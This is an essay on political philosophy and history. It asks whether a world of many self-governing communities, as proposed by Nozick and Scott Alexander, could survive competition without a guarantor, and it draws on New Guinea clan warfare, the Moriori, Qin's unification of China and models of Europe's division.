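# Whether a World of Many Self-Governing Communities Can Survive Competition Between Them

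## What an archipelago of communities is and how it could fail

In political philosophy, an archipelago is a world of many communities with different values and laws, whose members may leave for another community. The blogger Scott Alexander used the name for his version in 2014, but both the name and the idea are older. The blog Survey & Range credits the idea to several people, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas with his earlier "liberal archipelago", and Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin with their "patchwork" of small states. The idea is attractive because people who want a strict religious town and people who want a commune don't have to agree about religion or property, as long as they leave each other alone.

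Communities differ in more than their tastes. Some will have more children than others, get rich faster, or spend more on weapons. The two best-known versions of the idea include a good deal about how communities form and how people leave them, but little about whether the other communities could go on living by their own rules next to neighbors like these.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from a fantasy. You may create any world you like and fill it with any people you like, but they have the same power you have. If they would rather live without you, they can go off together and set up a world that contains everyone else. A world is stable when no rational member can imagine another that he would prefer and that he thinks would last. Bullies do badly under these rules. A group has no reason to keep a member who costs it more than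 he brings, and because any number of groups can bid for a useful member, nobody can hold on to him cheaply. (Nozick needs an extra rule to stop you from imagining people whose dearest wish is to be your slaves.)

The nearest thing to this on earth, which Nozick calls the framework, is a wide range of communities that anyone may found and that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they see fit. A community can be quite illiberal inside. It may ban books, regulate sex, or require all residents to share their income equally.

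One argument for the framework is that people are different, and no single society would suit them all. Another, Nozick argues, is that even if one society would suit everyone, nobody could work out what it was by thought alone, so people have to find it by trying communities and leaving or changing the ones they dislike. Some communities will empty, while others will flourish and be imitated. This process, which Nozick calls a filter device, removes the communities that cannot keep their members' voluntary loyalty.

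The framework needs a central authority, whose main job, in Nozick's view, is to stop some communities from invading others and seizing their people or property. It would also settle disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick admits that he leaves several problems unresolved. A person may want to leave after a community has paid for his education on the understanding that he would stay. Children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, even if their parents don't want them to. Someone must also control an authority strong enough to do all this, but Nozick sets that problem aside because he has nothing to add to the existing literature.

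He also acknowledges that real communities differ from those in the fantasy, where one association can affect another only by drawing away some of its members. Real communities have borders and neighbours, so they have foreign relations and need to defend themselves.

### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, begins with a wizard who reveals a chain of undiscovered islands. The wizard gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Most groups write a charter stating their ideals and system of government, which can be anything from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. They invite only people who agree with the charter.

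The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with a short list of powers. It bans war, and every community contributes to a common military that crushes any community that invades another. It also deals with harm that crosses borders. If some communities' carbon emissions threaten to ruin the others, UniGov tells them to stop and sends in the military if they refuse. Finally, it prevents what Alexander calls memetic contamination. Each community decides how much contact it wants with outside ideas, and nobody may broadcast into it or import televisions against its wishes.

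Children get the most attention because they never agreed to join their community. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket from a UniGov embassy. If a community uses even slight coercion to keep them, UniGov destroys its city and farmland. The capital admits everybody, so people who leave always have somewhere to go.

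Alexander answers some of the questions that Nozick left open, but his answers require a more intrusive government. Apart from the rules about children and some taxes to discourage people from enjoying a community's benefits and then leaving without paying for them, he thinks UniGov would do very little beyond keeping the peace.

### If nobody keeps the peace

Both writers assume, rather than argue, that the communities would be safe from one another. Nozick gives the job of protecting them to the central authority, and Alexander imagines a wizard who could strike down warmongers himself.

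This difficulty may have prompted Alexander's version. An anonymous user of the website Diffchecker posted a second version of Alexander's essay beside the familiar one. If it is genuine, the Archipelago started as an online role-playing game. Some players wanted medieval knights and others wanted mile-long starships, and it was hard to explain why the starship owners had not invaded the knights' lands. Alexander's solution was a world government with superhuman powers, which kept each homeland at its chosen level of technology and protected it from invasion by the others. This solution works only if such a government exists.

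Nozick's account of life without a state, from earlier in the same book, suggests what to expect otherwise. He imagines people hiring private agencies to protect them. The value of an agency's protection depends on how strong its rivals are, because the weaker agency's customers lose whenever two agencies fight. Those customers gradually move to the stronger agency, which weakens the other one further. Nozick concludes that each territory will end up with a single dominant agency or a federation of agencies.

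He is content with that result, since it shows how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. But the story assumes that the agencies try in good faith to respect those rights. He says that others might unite against an "outlaw" agency that does not, though he doubts that a boycott would do much. More hopefully, he argues that an open plunderer gets no willing cooperation from its victims, while a state gets plenty from its citizens. If the customers were whole communities, they would tend to turn to one strong protector for the same reasons, and everyone else would then depend on its good behaviour.

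A guarantor is whoever protects communities from one another, whether a central authority, a dominant state, an alliance or an enforced treaty. How badly a community needs one depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to take and hold something compared with protecting it. If a few defenders behind a wall can hold off a large army, a small community may survive on its own. If attacking is easy, it survives only while its neighbours choose not to attack or a guarantor restrains them.

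Nozick's filter removes communities that people don't want to live in. Where restraint fails, competitive selection acts as a second filter. It is the process by which traits that help a group grow, conquer or be copied become more common, whether or not anyone values them, and it can remove a community even if its members love it.

### Four routes to absorption

A community is absorbed when it loses the power to live by its own values even though its members would have preferred to continue. On Nozick's view, at least, a community that shrinks because its members have found somewhere they like better has not been absorbed, since his framework is meant to allow such moves.

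In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Andrew Schmookler (1984) gives the classic argument that one aggressor is enough to spread the ways of power among peaceful tribes. If every tribe chooses peace, all can have peace. If all but one do, a tribe next to the aggressor may meet one of four outcomes, and the ways of power spread in each. It may be destroyed, be conquered and transformed, flee and leave its land to the aggressor, or defend itself successfully. Schmookler argues that to defend itself successfully, the tribe has to adopt whatever innovations in organization or technology made the aggressor strong.

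Conquest is the most obvious way for an archipelago to fail. It ends a community's self-rule by definition, but does not always end its way of life. Schmookler himself points out that wars among Europe's industrial powers, and Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, changed the cultures of the conquered only to a limited degree. He expects deep transformation mostly where the winner won because its culture was better at generating power. This exception is a problem for an archipelago because its communities differ in culture by design, and some of those differences are bound to affect their power.

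A community can also lose its self-rule through economic dependence. If it relies on a neighbour for food, energy or credit, the neighbour can demand a change in its laws in return for continued supply. Alexander rules this out at the start by giving ships only to groups that can sustain themselves. But a community that makes everything at home forgoes the gains from trade, so it will probably grow more slowly than its neighbours and be more exposed to the other ways of losing self-rule.

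A community can also be replaced by a faster-growing population without being threatened. The larger group buys the surrounding land, moves in where it can, and outvotes the smaller one in whatever institutions they share. The original members may keep all their values but lose their influence over decisions.

The last route is imitation, in which the community keeps its independence by giving up the customs it wanted independence for. Schmookler's example is Japan, which industrialized to defend itself against the industrial West. His editor Jack Miles adds, citing a Japanese memoir, that Japan then regarded its conquests in East Asia as no more than a colonial empire of the Western kind. If that is right, Japan copied Western empire as well as Western industry, and its neighbours faced the choice Japan had faced.

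The parable deserves some caution. By Schmookler's own account on the website Daily Kos, the world ignored his theory rather than refuting or adopting it. His four outcomes also leave out an alliance among the threatened tribes, which could stop an aggressor with less change to any one of them. The parable shows that a single aggressor could be enough, but how often one has been is a historical question.

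UniGov blocks some of these routes better than others. Its military prevents conquest, which also removes the main reason for defensive imitation. Its broadcasting rules limit the gentler imitation that comes from watching the neighbours' television. Communities may restrict immigration, which slows replacement. But nothing limits how large or rich a community may become. Since every community contributes to the common military, one that outgrows the others for long enough could end up paying for most of it, and Alexander does not say who commands the military.

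### Losing share and losing self-rule

Small differences in growth rate become large differences in size if they last. If two communities start at the same size and one grows continuously at 2% a year and the other at 1%, then after *t* years the faster is e^(0.02t) times its original size and the slower e^(0.01t) times. The faster community's share of their combined size is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01t)).

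| Years | Slower community (start = 1) | Faster community (start = 1) | Faster community's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 73% |
| 200 | 7.4 | 55 | 88% |
| 500 | 148 | 22,026 | 99.3% |

Only the gap between the two rates affects the shares, so 5% against 4% gives the same last column. A head start doesn't help the slower community for long. If the faster community began with 1% of the total, it would have half after about 460 years.

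In the bottom row, the slower community has lost share but still governs itself. It is 148 times as large as when it began, it lives under laws it chose, and nobody has invaded it. It loses self-rule only if the other community is both able and willing to turn its increased share into control.

Whether a faster-growing community can conquer a slower one depends heavily on the offense-defense balance. Suppose that both communities put the same fraction of their resources into arms, and that an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win. The faster community reaches that ratio after about 230 years. If the attacker needs a hundred times as much, the faster community takes about 460 years. So a fixed advantage for the defender only postpones the danger, as long as the gap in growth persists and resources convert into force. Both conditions are open to doubt, because growth rates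 rarely stay apart for centuries and a small community with allies does not have to match its rival alone.

Whether a growing community comes to want its neighbour's land depends partly on what is growing. No island can hold 22,000 times its original population, so a community that grows by adding people will run out of room. One that grows by having better ideas may never need more land.

A community's survival also depends on its neighbours' values. Nozick distinguishes "existential" utopians, who are satisfied if their way of life exists somewhere, from "missionary" ones, who hope to persuade everybody, and "imperialistic" ones, who are prepared to force them. A slower community can tolerate a neighbour with 99.3% of everything if that neighbour is existential and stays that way, but if the neighbour is imperialistic, the slower community has to hope that conquest would not be worth the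 resources.

Nozick offers a reason to expect restraint, in reply to the worry that economic inequality leads to political inequality. He says the rich seek political power largely because the state can hand out economic favours. A minimal state can't, which removes most of the motive and makes it the least attractive kind of state to capture. He allows that some people would still enjoy dominating others for its own sake. I think the argument is decent for politics inside a community but much weaker between communities. A neighbour's land is worth having whether or not the central authority hands out subsidies, and anyone who wants that land has good reason to capture an authority that commands the strongest army, even if it does nothing else.

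### No spare islands

An obvious objection to Alexander's story is that the wizard solves too many of the problems. He supplies empty land, so no founder has to displace anyone, and he removes nearly all outside enemies. Alexander mentions a "barbaric outside world" against which the Archipelago upholds civilization, but the only task he gives UniGov's military is policing the members.

Alexander concedes that there is no vast unsettled frontier and that the Archipelago doesn't look like a practical solution to real problems. He adds another difficulty, that people seldom leave even when they can. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, but hardly any do so for political reasons.

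He replies that the Archipelago is a pure case to compare ourselves with, and that it is worth moving towards in small steps, which don't require actual islands. Canadians could let a conservative Christian law school keep its own rules. People could sort themselves into subcultures and online communities, whose norms already shape daily life more than some national laws do.

I think that is a good answer to the charge that the thought experiment is useless, but it doesn't address security. A subculture needs no land or army because it sits inside a country that has both, and the country's police and soldiers do the job UniGov would do. The shortage of islands makes such a guarantor more important. The online book *Meaningness* concludes that if different systems have to live side by side, there must be an overarching government whose main job is to keep them from interfering with each other.

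Nozick warns that when we cannot meet all the conditions of an ideal, it isn't obvious that we should meet as many as we can, because coming close may be worse than something quite different. This applies to the marginal strategy too. A country that broke up into self-governing communities would gain variety and more ways for people to leave, but if the common defense did not survive the breakup, each community would be easier to conquer than the whole country had been.

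## Small societies at war in New Guinea and the Chatham Islands

New Guinea has had farming for almost as long as the Middle East, but no large state ever formed there to keep the peace between its clans. They lived this way for thousands of years and fought often. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 35% of men died of causes related to war.

### How often a clan disappeared

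Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) asked in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* whether competition between groups could explain customs that benefit a group as a whole. This explanation requires groups with useful customs to outlast groups without them, so they searched anthropologists' records of fighting between highland clans in New Guinea to find out how often groups came to an end.

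Using Meggitt's data, they calculated that 18% of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports rates of 1.6% to 31.3% for other New Guinea peoples, with a median of 16.7%. The typical rate is a little uncertain, since Zhang and Mace's *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (2021) cites the same study for a rate of 10%.

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), two of whom worked on the study, explain in a later paper, *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, that an "extinct" clan is one that no longer exists as a social unit, though most of its members survived. Typically, a clan lost a war to a neighbour and its people scattered to other clans, where most already had relatives by marriage or descent.

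This is a very pure form of absorption. An archipelago is supposed to protect its members by letting them join another community, and in New Guinea that option saved people's lives but didn't preserve their clan.

Finding refuge with other groups probably did little to preserve a defeated clan's customs. Richerson and colleagues point out that refugees carry their genes with them, so a clan's defeat does not remove its genes from the population. But people tend to copy what the majority around them does, and hosts punish refugees who break the local rules. A defeated clan's grandchildren would mostly have grown up with the customs of whoever took the family in.

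### Slow for a custom, fast for a clan

Suppose that one clan in ten has a custom that completely protects it from destruction. The other clans disappear at the rates found in New Guinea, and surviving clans of both kinds split to fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If *e* is the share of unprotected clans lost in a generation, the ratio of protected to unprotected clans is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *e*) each generation. For nine clans in ten to have the custom, the ratio must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, which takes ln 81 / −ln(1 − *e*) generations.

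In the table, the extinction rates come from the New Guinea study and the other two columns from this simple model.

| Clans lost per generation | Chance that an unprotected clan lasts 100 years | Years for the custom to go from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 94% | 6,800 |
| 10% (as cited by Zhang and Mace) | 66% | 1,040 |
| 16.7% (median) | 48% | 600 |
| 18% (Mae Enga) | 45% | 550 |
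| 31.3% (highest) | 22% | 290 |

The custom would spread in half the time if only clans that had it took over the empty places. But no real custom makes a clan indestructible, and one that only halved the risk of destruction would take about 1,150 years to spread at the median rate.

The process is slow because each step requires a war to destroy one clan and another clan to grow into its place. Even in a very violent region, most clans survive any given generation. Customs can also spread without a clan being destroyed. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, includes two ways this can happen, in which people copy the traits of successful groups or move to those groups. Both could work much faster because neither has to wait for a defeat.

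At the median extinction rate, a single clan has slightly less than an even chance of lasting 100 years. If the communities of an archipelago faced those odds, about half the founding charters would be gone within a century, long before anyone could tell which kind of charter was winning.

These extinction rates show that selection between clans could have happened, but they are weak evidence that it did. Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea records contained little information about which customs the winners had and the losers lacked. Their clearer case comes from southern Sudan, where two cattle-keeping peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, had different rules about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced how the Nuer rules led to larger tribes. Larger tribes could send more men to fight, and in the 19th and early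 20th centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. Many of the defeated Dinka lineages became Nuer.

If Kelly is right, a marriage custom determined which people kept its land. This is a difficulty for an archipelago, where communities are supposed to choose their family rules based on their values.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's doubts that selection works well on customs. He argues that people learn from many members of their community and from their surroundings, and rarely copy one person faithfully. A custom then has no clear line of descent along which selection could build it up. This objection weakens the claim that useful customs steadily accumulate through wars between groups, but a defeated clan has lost its self-rule whether or not the victor's customs spread.

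### So much war and no states

Turchin argues that war is the main force behind the growth of large states. He discusses New Guinea because people kept objecting that, if war builds states, an island with this much war should have had some.

Turchin argues that the fighting took place on a very small scale. Several clans make up a tribe, tribes belong to a dialect group such as the Mae Enga, and dialect groups belong to a larger people with its own language. When one clan destroyed another, the two usually spoke the same language. Clans rose and fell quickly, tribes more slowly, and whole language groups hardly at all. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that language groups seldom wiped each other out.

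He puts this down to mountains and thick forest. The Caucasus and the uplands of Southeast Asia are also rugged and have many languages. The Eurasian steppe, by contrast, is a flat grassland where one people after another spread over thousands of kilometres. Speakers of Iranian languages held much of it three thousand years ago, Turkic and Mongolic nomads expanded across it in the Middle Ages, and Russians later moved east along its northern edge. Nearly everyone there now speaks a language one of these peoples brought.

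The New Guinea highlands favoured defenders only against distant attackers. A clan could destroy the clan in the next valley but could not hold a whole region.

Terrain may not be the whole explanation. Doug Jones, commenting on Turchin's post, suggests that grain is easier for rulers to tax than root crops because farmers have to harvest it and store it in one place. He also notes that states rarely arise from nothing and mostly form in response to a neighbouring state, so New Guinea may have lacked a first one. Another commenter, writing from memory, names one people, the Telefolip, who extended their rule over about five neighbouring tribes.

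Whichever explanation is right, New Guinea kept its variety of languages for thousands of years, but a member of a particular clan could not count on his grandchildren living under its rules. When a highland clan was lost, many others remained with the same language and, presumably, much the same way of life. An archipelago whose communities are all different is in a worse position, because when one falls, no other community like it remains.

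### The Moriori and Nunuku's Law

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, which lie 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua saw bloody conflict between the Hamata, the tribe descended from the founding ancestor, and people who had arrived later. He permanently banned murder and cannibalism. By Te Ara's count, 24 generations passed between Nunuku's ban on war and 1835.

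The Moriori thus lived for centuries in the version of Schmookler's parable in which every tribe chooses peace. They did so without a wizard or a UniGov, but they had no neighbors who might choose war.

The Moriori's isolation ended in stages. The British ship *Chatham* reached the islands in 1791, and sealers and whalers visited often from the early 1800s. They brought diseases to which the Moriori had no immunity. Some of the crewmen were Māori, and a few of these settled among the Moriori. News of the islands reached the mainland through them.

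The conquest began with two voyages by the ship *Rodney*. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the first left Wellington on 14 November 1835 and arrived three days later. The second left on 30 November with about 430 people and arrived on 5 December. In all, about 900 people came from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, who were looking for new territory, and the Moriori welcomed them.

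A Moriori council met at Te Awapātiki to decide how to respond to the newcomers, which suggests that the Moriori saw a real choice to make. They decided not to kill. The chiefs of the two Māori tribes set out to walk the land and claim it. Following their own custom, they killed about one Moriori in every five or six and enslaved the rest. The Moriori later took pride in never having killed a single Māori.

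Te Ara puts the number killed at more than 200, which implies that somewhat over 1,000 Moriori were living on the islands when the ships came. By 1862 there were 101. Most of that decline came after the killings, from disease and demoralisation. Disease would have killed some Moriori even without a conquest. Influenza and measles epidemics struck the islands in 1838 and 1840, and Māori died of them too.

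The Moriori survived as a people, according to Davis and Solomon's entry on them in Te Ara, and the story that they died out is false. The entry also corrects an older belief that the Moriori were Melanesian. They are of Polynesian descent.

Nobody can know whether the Moriori would have kept their freedom if they had abandoned Nunuku's Law and fought. The two sides were fairly close in number, but the Moriori had kept the peace for 24 generations, and sealers' diseases had been among them for decades. The law spared the newcomers any losses they might have suffered in a fight. Alexander's communities may turn immigrants away, but a refusal is unlikely to hold if the people who make it won't use force and have no guarantor to use it for them.

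For 44 years after the *Chatham* called, the Moriori dealt with outsiders and kept their law and their land. They lost their self-rule soon after a group arrived that wanted the islands and was prepared to kill for them. That group didn't need to be the most powerful society in the region. It only had to hear about the islands and get passage on a ship, and European trade had made both possible. A remote community can't preserve its own isolation when that isolation depends on how well other people can sail.

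### Destroyed, absorbed, driven out or made alike

This outcome fits Schmookler's argument that isolation only postpones the confrontation, because competing societies keep growing more powerful until they can reach the ones that stood apart. His example is Asia, whose civilizations could go on as before while competition was producing powerful nation-states in Europe. In the last three centuries, those states became strong enough to threaten the Asian civilizations.

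The Chatham Islands fit the parable well, but New Guinea fits it less well, because its clans fought for thousands of years without producing a power that could take over the island. The parable describes the direction in which competition pushes societies, but not how quickly they move, and in difficult terrain they can hardly move at all. A delay of several thousand years is almost as good as safety for people deciding whether to found a community.

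The four outcomes that Schmookler allows a threatened tribe (destruction, absorption, flight and imitation) also overlap in practice. A beaten New Guinea clan both fled and was absorbed, since its members escaped by joining other clans. The Moriori suffered killing and enslavement, had nowhere to flee, and refused to imitate their attackers. Schmookler's claim that the ways of power spread in every case is true of the Chatham Islands as a territory, where people who killed for land took control from people who did not, but it isn't true of the Moriori themselves. They kept their law while losing everything it was supposed to protect, which shows that a community can refuse to become like its attacker if its members accept defeat.

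Schmookler could answer the objection that he leaves out alliances by saying that an alliance is another innovation in organization, so tribes that form one have started to imitate their enemy. This is partly right, because an alliance needs common plans and a commander. But a tribe that lends its neighbours fifty men every summer can still marry, worship and share out land as it likes, while one that rebuilds itself for war may not be able to. Counting both as imitation hides this difference in how much of its own way of life a tribe can keep, which is what matters most to an archipelago of self-governing communities.

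European states repeatedly formed alliances against conquerors, but the Moriori could not have done so. Such an alliance needs other communities that fear the same attacker and can send help in time. The Moriori had no neighbours within 700 km, and the tribes on the nearest mainland included the ones that came to take their land.

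## Why China was unified by conquest and Europe was not

Unlike the Moriori, the states of ancient China had plenty of possible allies, and for more than three centuries they stopped one another from conquering the rest. The political scientist Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) describes several states that tried. An alliance led by Qi stopped Chu, a large southern state, in 656 BCE, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BCE but overreached, and a neighbour conquered it in 473. Wei attacked the states around it in the 350s and 340s BCE until Qi defeated it. Qi then tried too, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BCE.

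The state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE, although this system had probably seemed to work to people living in 284 BCE.

Europe between 1495 and 1815 also had rival states, frequent wars and alliances against whichever state seemed strongest, but nobody conquered all of it. An archipelago without a guarantor would likewise depend on weaker communities allying against the strongest, so it matters why such alliances failed in China and succeeded in Europe.

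### How Qin conquered its six rivals

Qin, at the western edge of the system, began as one of the weaker great powers and lost much land to Wei between 419 and 385 BCE. From 356 BCE its minister Shang Yang rebuilt the state around war. Officials gave land to every registered man, then taxed away nearly everything his household produced beyond what it needed to live. One estimate puts the burden at almost two-thirds of output, though Hui notes that nobody has studied it systematically. All men owed military service. Soldiers who won received land, honours and servants, and Qin became notorious for promoting men who brought back an enemy's head. Deserters faced torture or death. Nobles lost their hold on government, and the court ruled through prefectures, counties, townships and villages, down to the individual household.

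Qin copied most of these reforms from earlier contenders, above all Wei, but in Hui's view it applied them more thoroughly than anyone before. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers, about one every 27 years. From 356 to 221 BCE it started 51 of 95, more than one every three years, and won 47 of the 51.

In the 330s and 320s BCE, some diplomats began urging the other six states (Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi) to unite against Qin, a policy called *hezong*. The policy mostly failed. Qin made 51 attacks and faced only eight joint responses. It defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did too little damage to stop its rise.

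Greed was part of the problem. The six other states fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state whose army was busy elsewhere. The strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king, "Even blood brothers fight over money." It also took a long time to become clear that Qin was the state to fear, because Qi was stronger until 288 BCE. Qin encouraged the others to unite against Qi, and in 284 they crushed it, though it was one of the few states that could have stood up to Qin.

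Qin also worked to split its enemies through a policy called *lianheng*. In 312 BCE the two strongest states, Qi and Chu, were allies. Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. He accepted, but Qin gave him only six. He attacked Qin twice in revenge and lost both times. Qi did not intervene, and he ended up giving Qin 600 *li* and two cities.

By 257 BCE, Qin held about half the territory in the system. It killed defeated soldiers in such numbers that their states could not rebuild their armies. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought both available policies led to ruin. A state that sided with Qin would lose its land piece by piece, and one that resisted would exhaust itself rescuing neighbours who were about to fall anyway.

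As late as 247 BCE, an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that.

Until then Qin had expanded gradually, taking nearby land and using it as a base for the next war. The adviser Li Si urged the king to finish quickly, before the other states could recover and unite again. Qin began the final conquests in 236 BCE, combining invasions with large bribes, and each state fought alone. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

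Qin found it fairly easy to govern the states it conquered because they had already built tax systems and bureaucracies, which it turned into new prefectures and counties. Schmookler lists imitation as an alternative to conquest, but these states had built those institutions by imitation and were conquered anyway.

### Five hundred polities, then twenty-five

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Reflections on the History of European State-Making* (1975), estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The first figure is rough because it depends on whether one counts territories such as a bishop's lands inside the Holy Roman Empire as independent. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a net loss of 17% per 25-year generation. That is almost exactly the median rate at which clans disappeared in New Guinea, but there new clans replaced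 the old ones.

So most of Europe's polities did lose their independence. What never happened was the last step, from a couple of dozen states to one.

Hui argues that Europe was not unified because the rulers who tried to dominate it were bad at building states. When France and the Habsburgs fought over Italy from the 1490s, they hired mercenaries, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices. These were quick ways to pay for a campaign, but they weakened the state afterwards. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took control of future taxes, and men who had bought their posts pocketed the revenue. Even winners struggled to hold what they had taken, so wars tended to leave territory divided much as before and rarely threatened a sovereign state's survival. Hui makes an exception for small units that the others did not recognise as sovereign, and a great many of Tilly's 500 must have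 been units of this kind.

After its revolution, France did adopt something like Qin's programme, with conscription, a national tax system and promotion by merit. By 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating the continent. Hui gives several reasons why he failed where Qin succeeded. The French reforms were so sudden that they alarmed everyone, whereas Qin had seemed for decades only to be catching up. Napoleon's allies supplied half of the 600,000 men he led into Russia in 1812, while Qin had raised 600,000 against Chu from its own population. Because he needed allies, he could not destroy the armies of the states he defeated, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt theirs and turned on him. Britain also had the money to tempt his allies away.

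Hui's account explains well why particular bids failed, but the reforms may explain less than Hui thinks. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) points out that other Chinese states made similar ones. Hui could reply that Qin's went further. China's later reunifications are harder to explain. The Qin dynasty collapsed within fifteen years of unification, yet later dynasties repeatedly reunited the empire. By the paper's count, China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911. Qin's skill at war and deceit can't account for that. Hui answers that Qin's bureaucracy outlasted the dynasty and made the empire easier to rebuild.

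### Why nobody rebuilt Rome

Rome, a comparable empire, ruled much of Europe for about 500 years. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel asks why no one did so again. Koyama, a co-author of the fractured-land paper, reviews Scheidel's argument favourably in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021).

Scheidel argues that Rome rose in conditions that never recurred. It put a far larger share of its people under arms than its rivals did. Koyama calculates that about 5% of the population served in 225 BCE, when less than 1% was normal for a farming society. Most of Rome's neighbours were weak, and Carthage was its only serious rival at sea. After defeating Carthage, Rome came to control the entire Mediterranean coast, and no later power has held all of it for long.

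After the western Roman Empire fell, its tax system gradually disappeared. Without it, rulers could not raise large armies and had to bargain with their nobles for support. The Catholic Church, which no king controlled, played rulers off against one another. In China, by contrast, each new dynasty could restore the land tax and use it to fund an army. The longer Europe stayed divided, the better established its separate states became, and when the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon tried to dominate the continent, the other powers combined against them.

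Scheidel tests this by looking for the smallest change in events that would have produced a second lasting empire. The best chance he finds is the first, when the emperor Justinian retook Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, but he thinks even that was very unlikely to succeed, since plague and invasion soon undid it. The method depends heavily on a historian's judgment of what counts as a small change, but it addresses the long run, which Hui's account of Qin's victory leaves mostly unexplained. In an interview with Stanford News (2019), Scheidel calls the result of Europe's lasting division "a violently competitive state system".

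### How much the terrain explains

The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the simpler explanation that mountains, forests and an indented coastline broke Europe into pieces. The usual objection is that China is more mountainous, since mountains cover over 37% of modern China and little more than 10% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that where the mountains are matters more than how much land they cover. Europe's ranges cut Italy and Spain off from France, leaving several centres of roughly equal size. China's most rugged country is in the south and west, which leaves a large fertile plain in the north.

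To test the idea, they divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk. Every hexagon begins as an independent polity in 1000 BCE, and the simulation then runs in five-year steps to 1500 CE. At each step a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and this happens more often where the land is fertile. If different polities own the two hexagons, they go to war, and a winner annexes the hexagon it was fighting for. The chance that polity A beats polity B is

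A's resources / (A's resources + B's resources) × 1 / (1 + *d*),

where *d* is the difficulty of conquest in the harder of the two hexagons, given its terrain and climate. On easy ground *d* is 0, and two equal polities each win half the time. In very rugged country *d* is about 2, so each wins one war in six and the remaining two-thirds change nothing. A polity with three times its enemy's resources wins 75% of its wars on easy ground and 25% in the mountains. Polities can also conquer across narrow seas, though less easily, and hexagons on a border sometimes break away.

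A region's unification score is the sum of the squares of each polity's share of its hexagons. The score is 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal states. Averaged over 30 runs, China's score passed 0.5 around 500 CE and was close to 1 by 1500, when Europe's was still about 0.2.

They then took away parts of the geography to see which ones mattered.

| Removed from the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
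| Nothing | China unifies; Europe stays divided |
| Heat and cold as obstacles | China still unifies faster, but Europe is less divided by 1500 |
| All obstacles of terrain, climate and sea | China unifies first; Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Differences in the fertility of land | Almost the same as with nothing removed |
| All obstacles and all differences in fertility | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

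Either the mountains or the location of the good farmland is enough on its own to make China unify before Europe. Without the obstacles, Europe's fertile land is still too scattered for quick conquest, but an empire from the east eventually takes over the west.

Another set of runs started from the map of 250 CE, when the Roman Empire still existed. When the simulated empire collapsed, it never re-formed, while China reunified after every collapse. This agrees with Scheidel and means Europe's division doesn't depend on how the simulation starts.

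The simulated polities do not make alliances or reform their taxes. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suspect that alliances would strengthen their result, because Europe had several strong centres around which a coalition could form. In China, they argue, a weak state did better by joining the northern power, so balancing was probably never stable there. Hui's history fits this argument poorly, because Chinese states balanced against one another with some success for over three centuries, and an alliance beat Qin as late as 247 BCE.

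The simulation also did poorly outside Eurasia at first. It produced great empires in Argentina and the eastern United States until the researchers accounted for how slowly maize had spread and where people used guano as fertiliser. These corrections are sensible, but the researchers made them knowing where the empires had been.

Some evidence points the other way. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) models the transport routes of Rome and imperial China as networks. When every link longer than a day's journey is removed, the Chinese network breaks into small fragments, while a large part of the Mediterranean one stays connected. This suggests that a large territory was harder to hold together in China, even though China kept reuniting. This model treats the sea as an easy route, while the other model treats it as a barrier to conquest. Both can be right, since the Mediterranean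 was an easy route for Rome once it controlled the whole coast, but a barrier for later rulers who had to share it.

Geography is probably a better explanation for China's repeated reunification than for Qin's victory in 221 BCE. In the basic version of the simulation, no unifier of China starts from the north-western region where Qin began. Unifiers can start there only when the researchers add the steppe, its nomads and the soft, easily farmed soil nearby. Hui's account of reforms, bribes and broken alliances is more useful for explaining who won and how.

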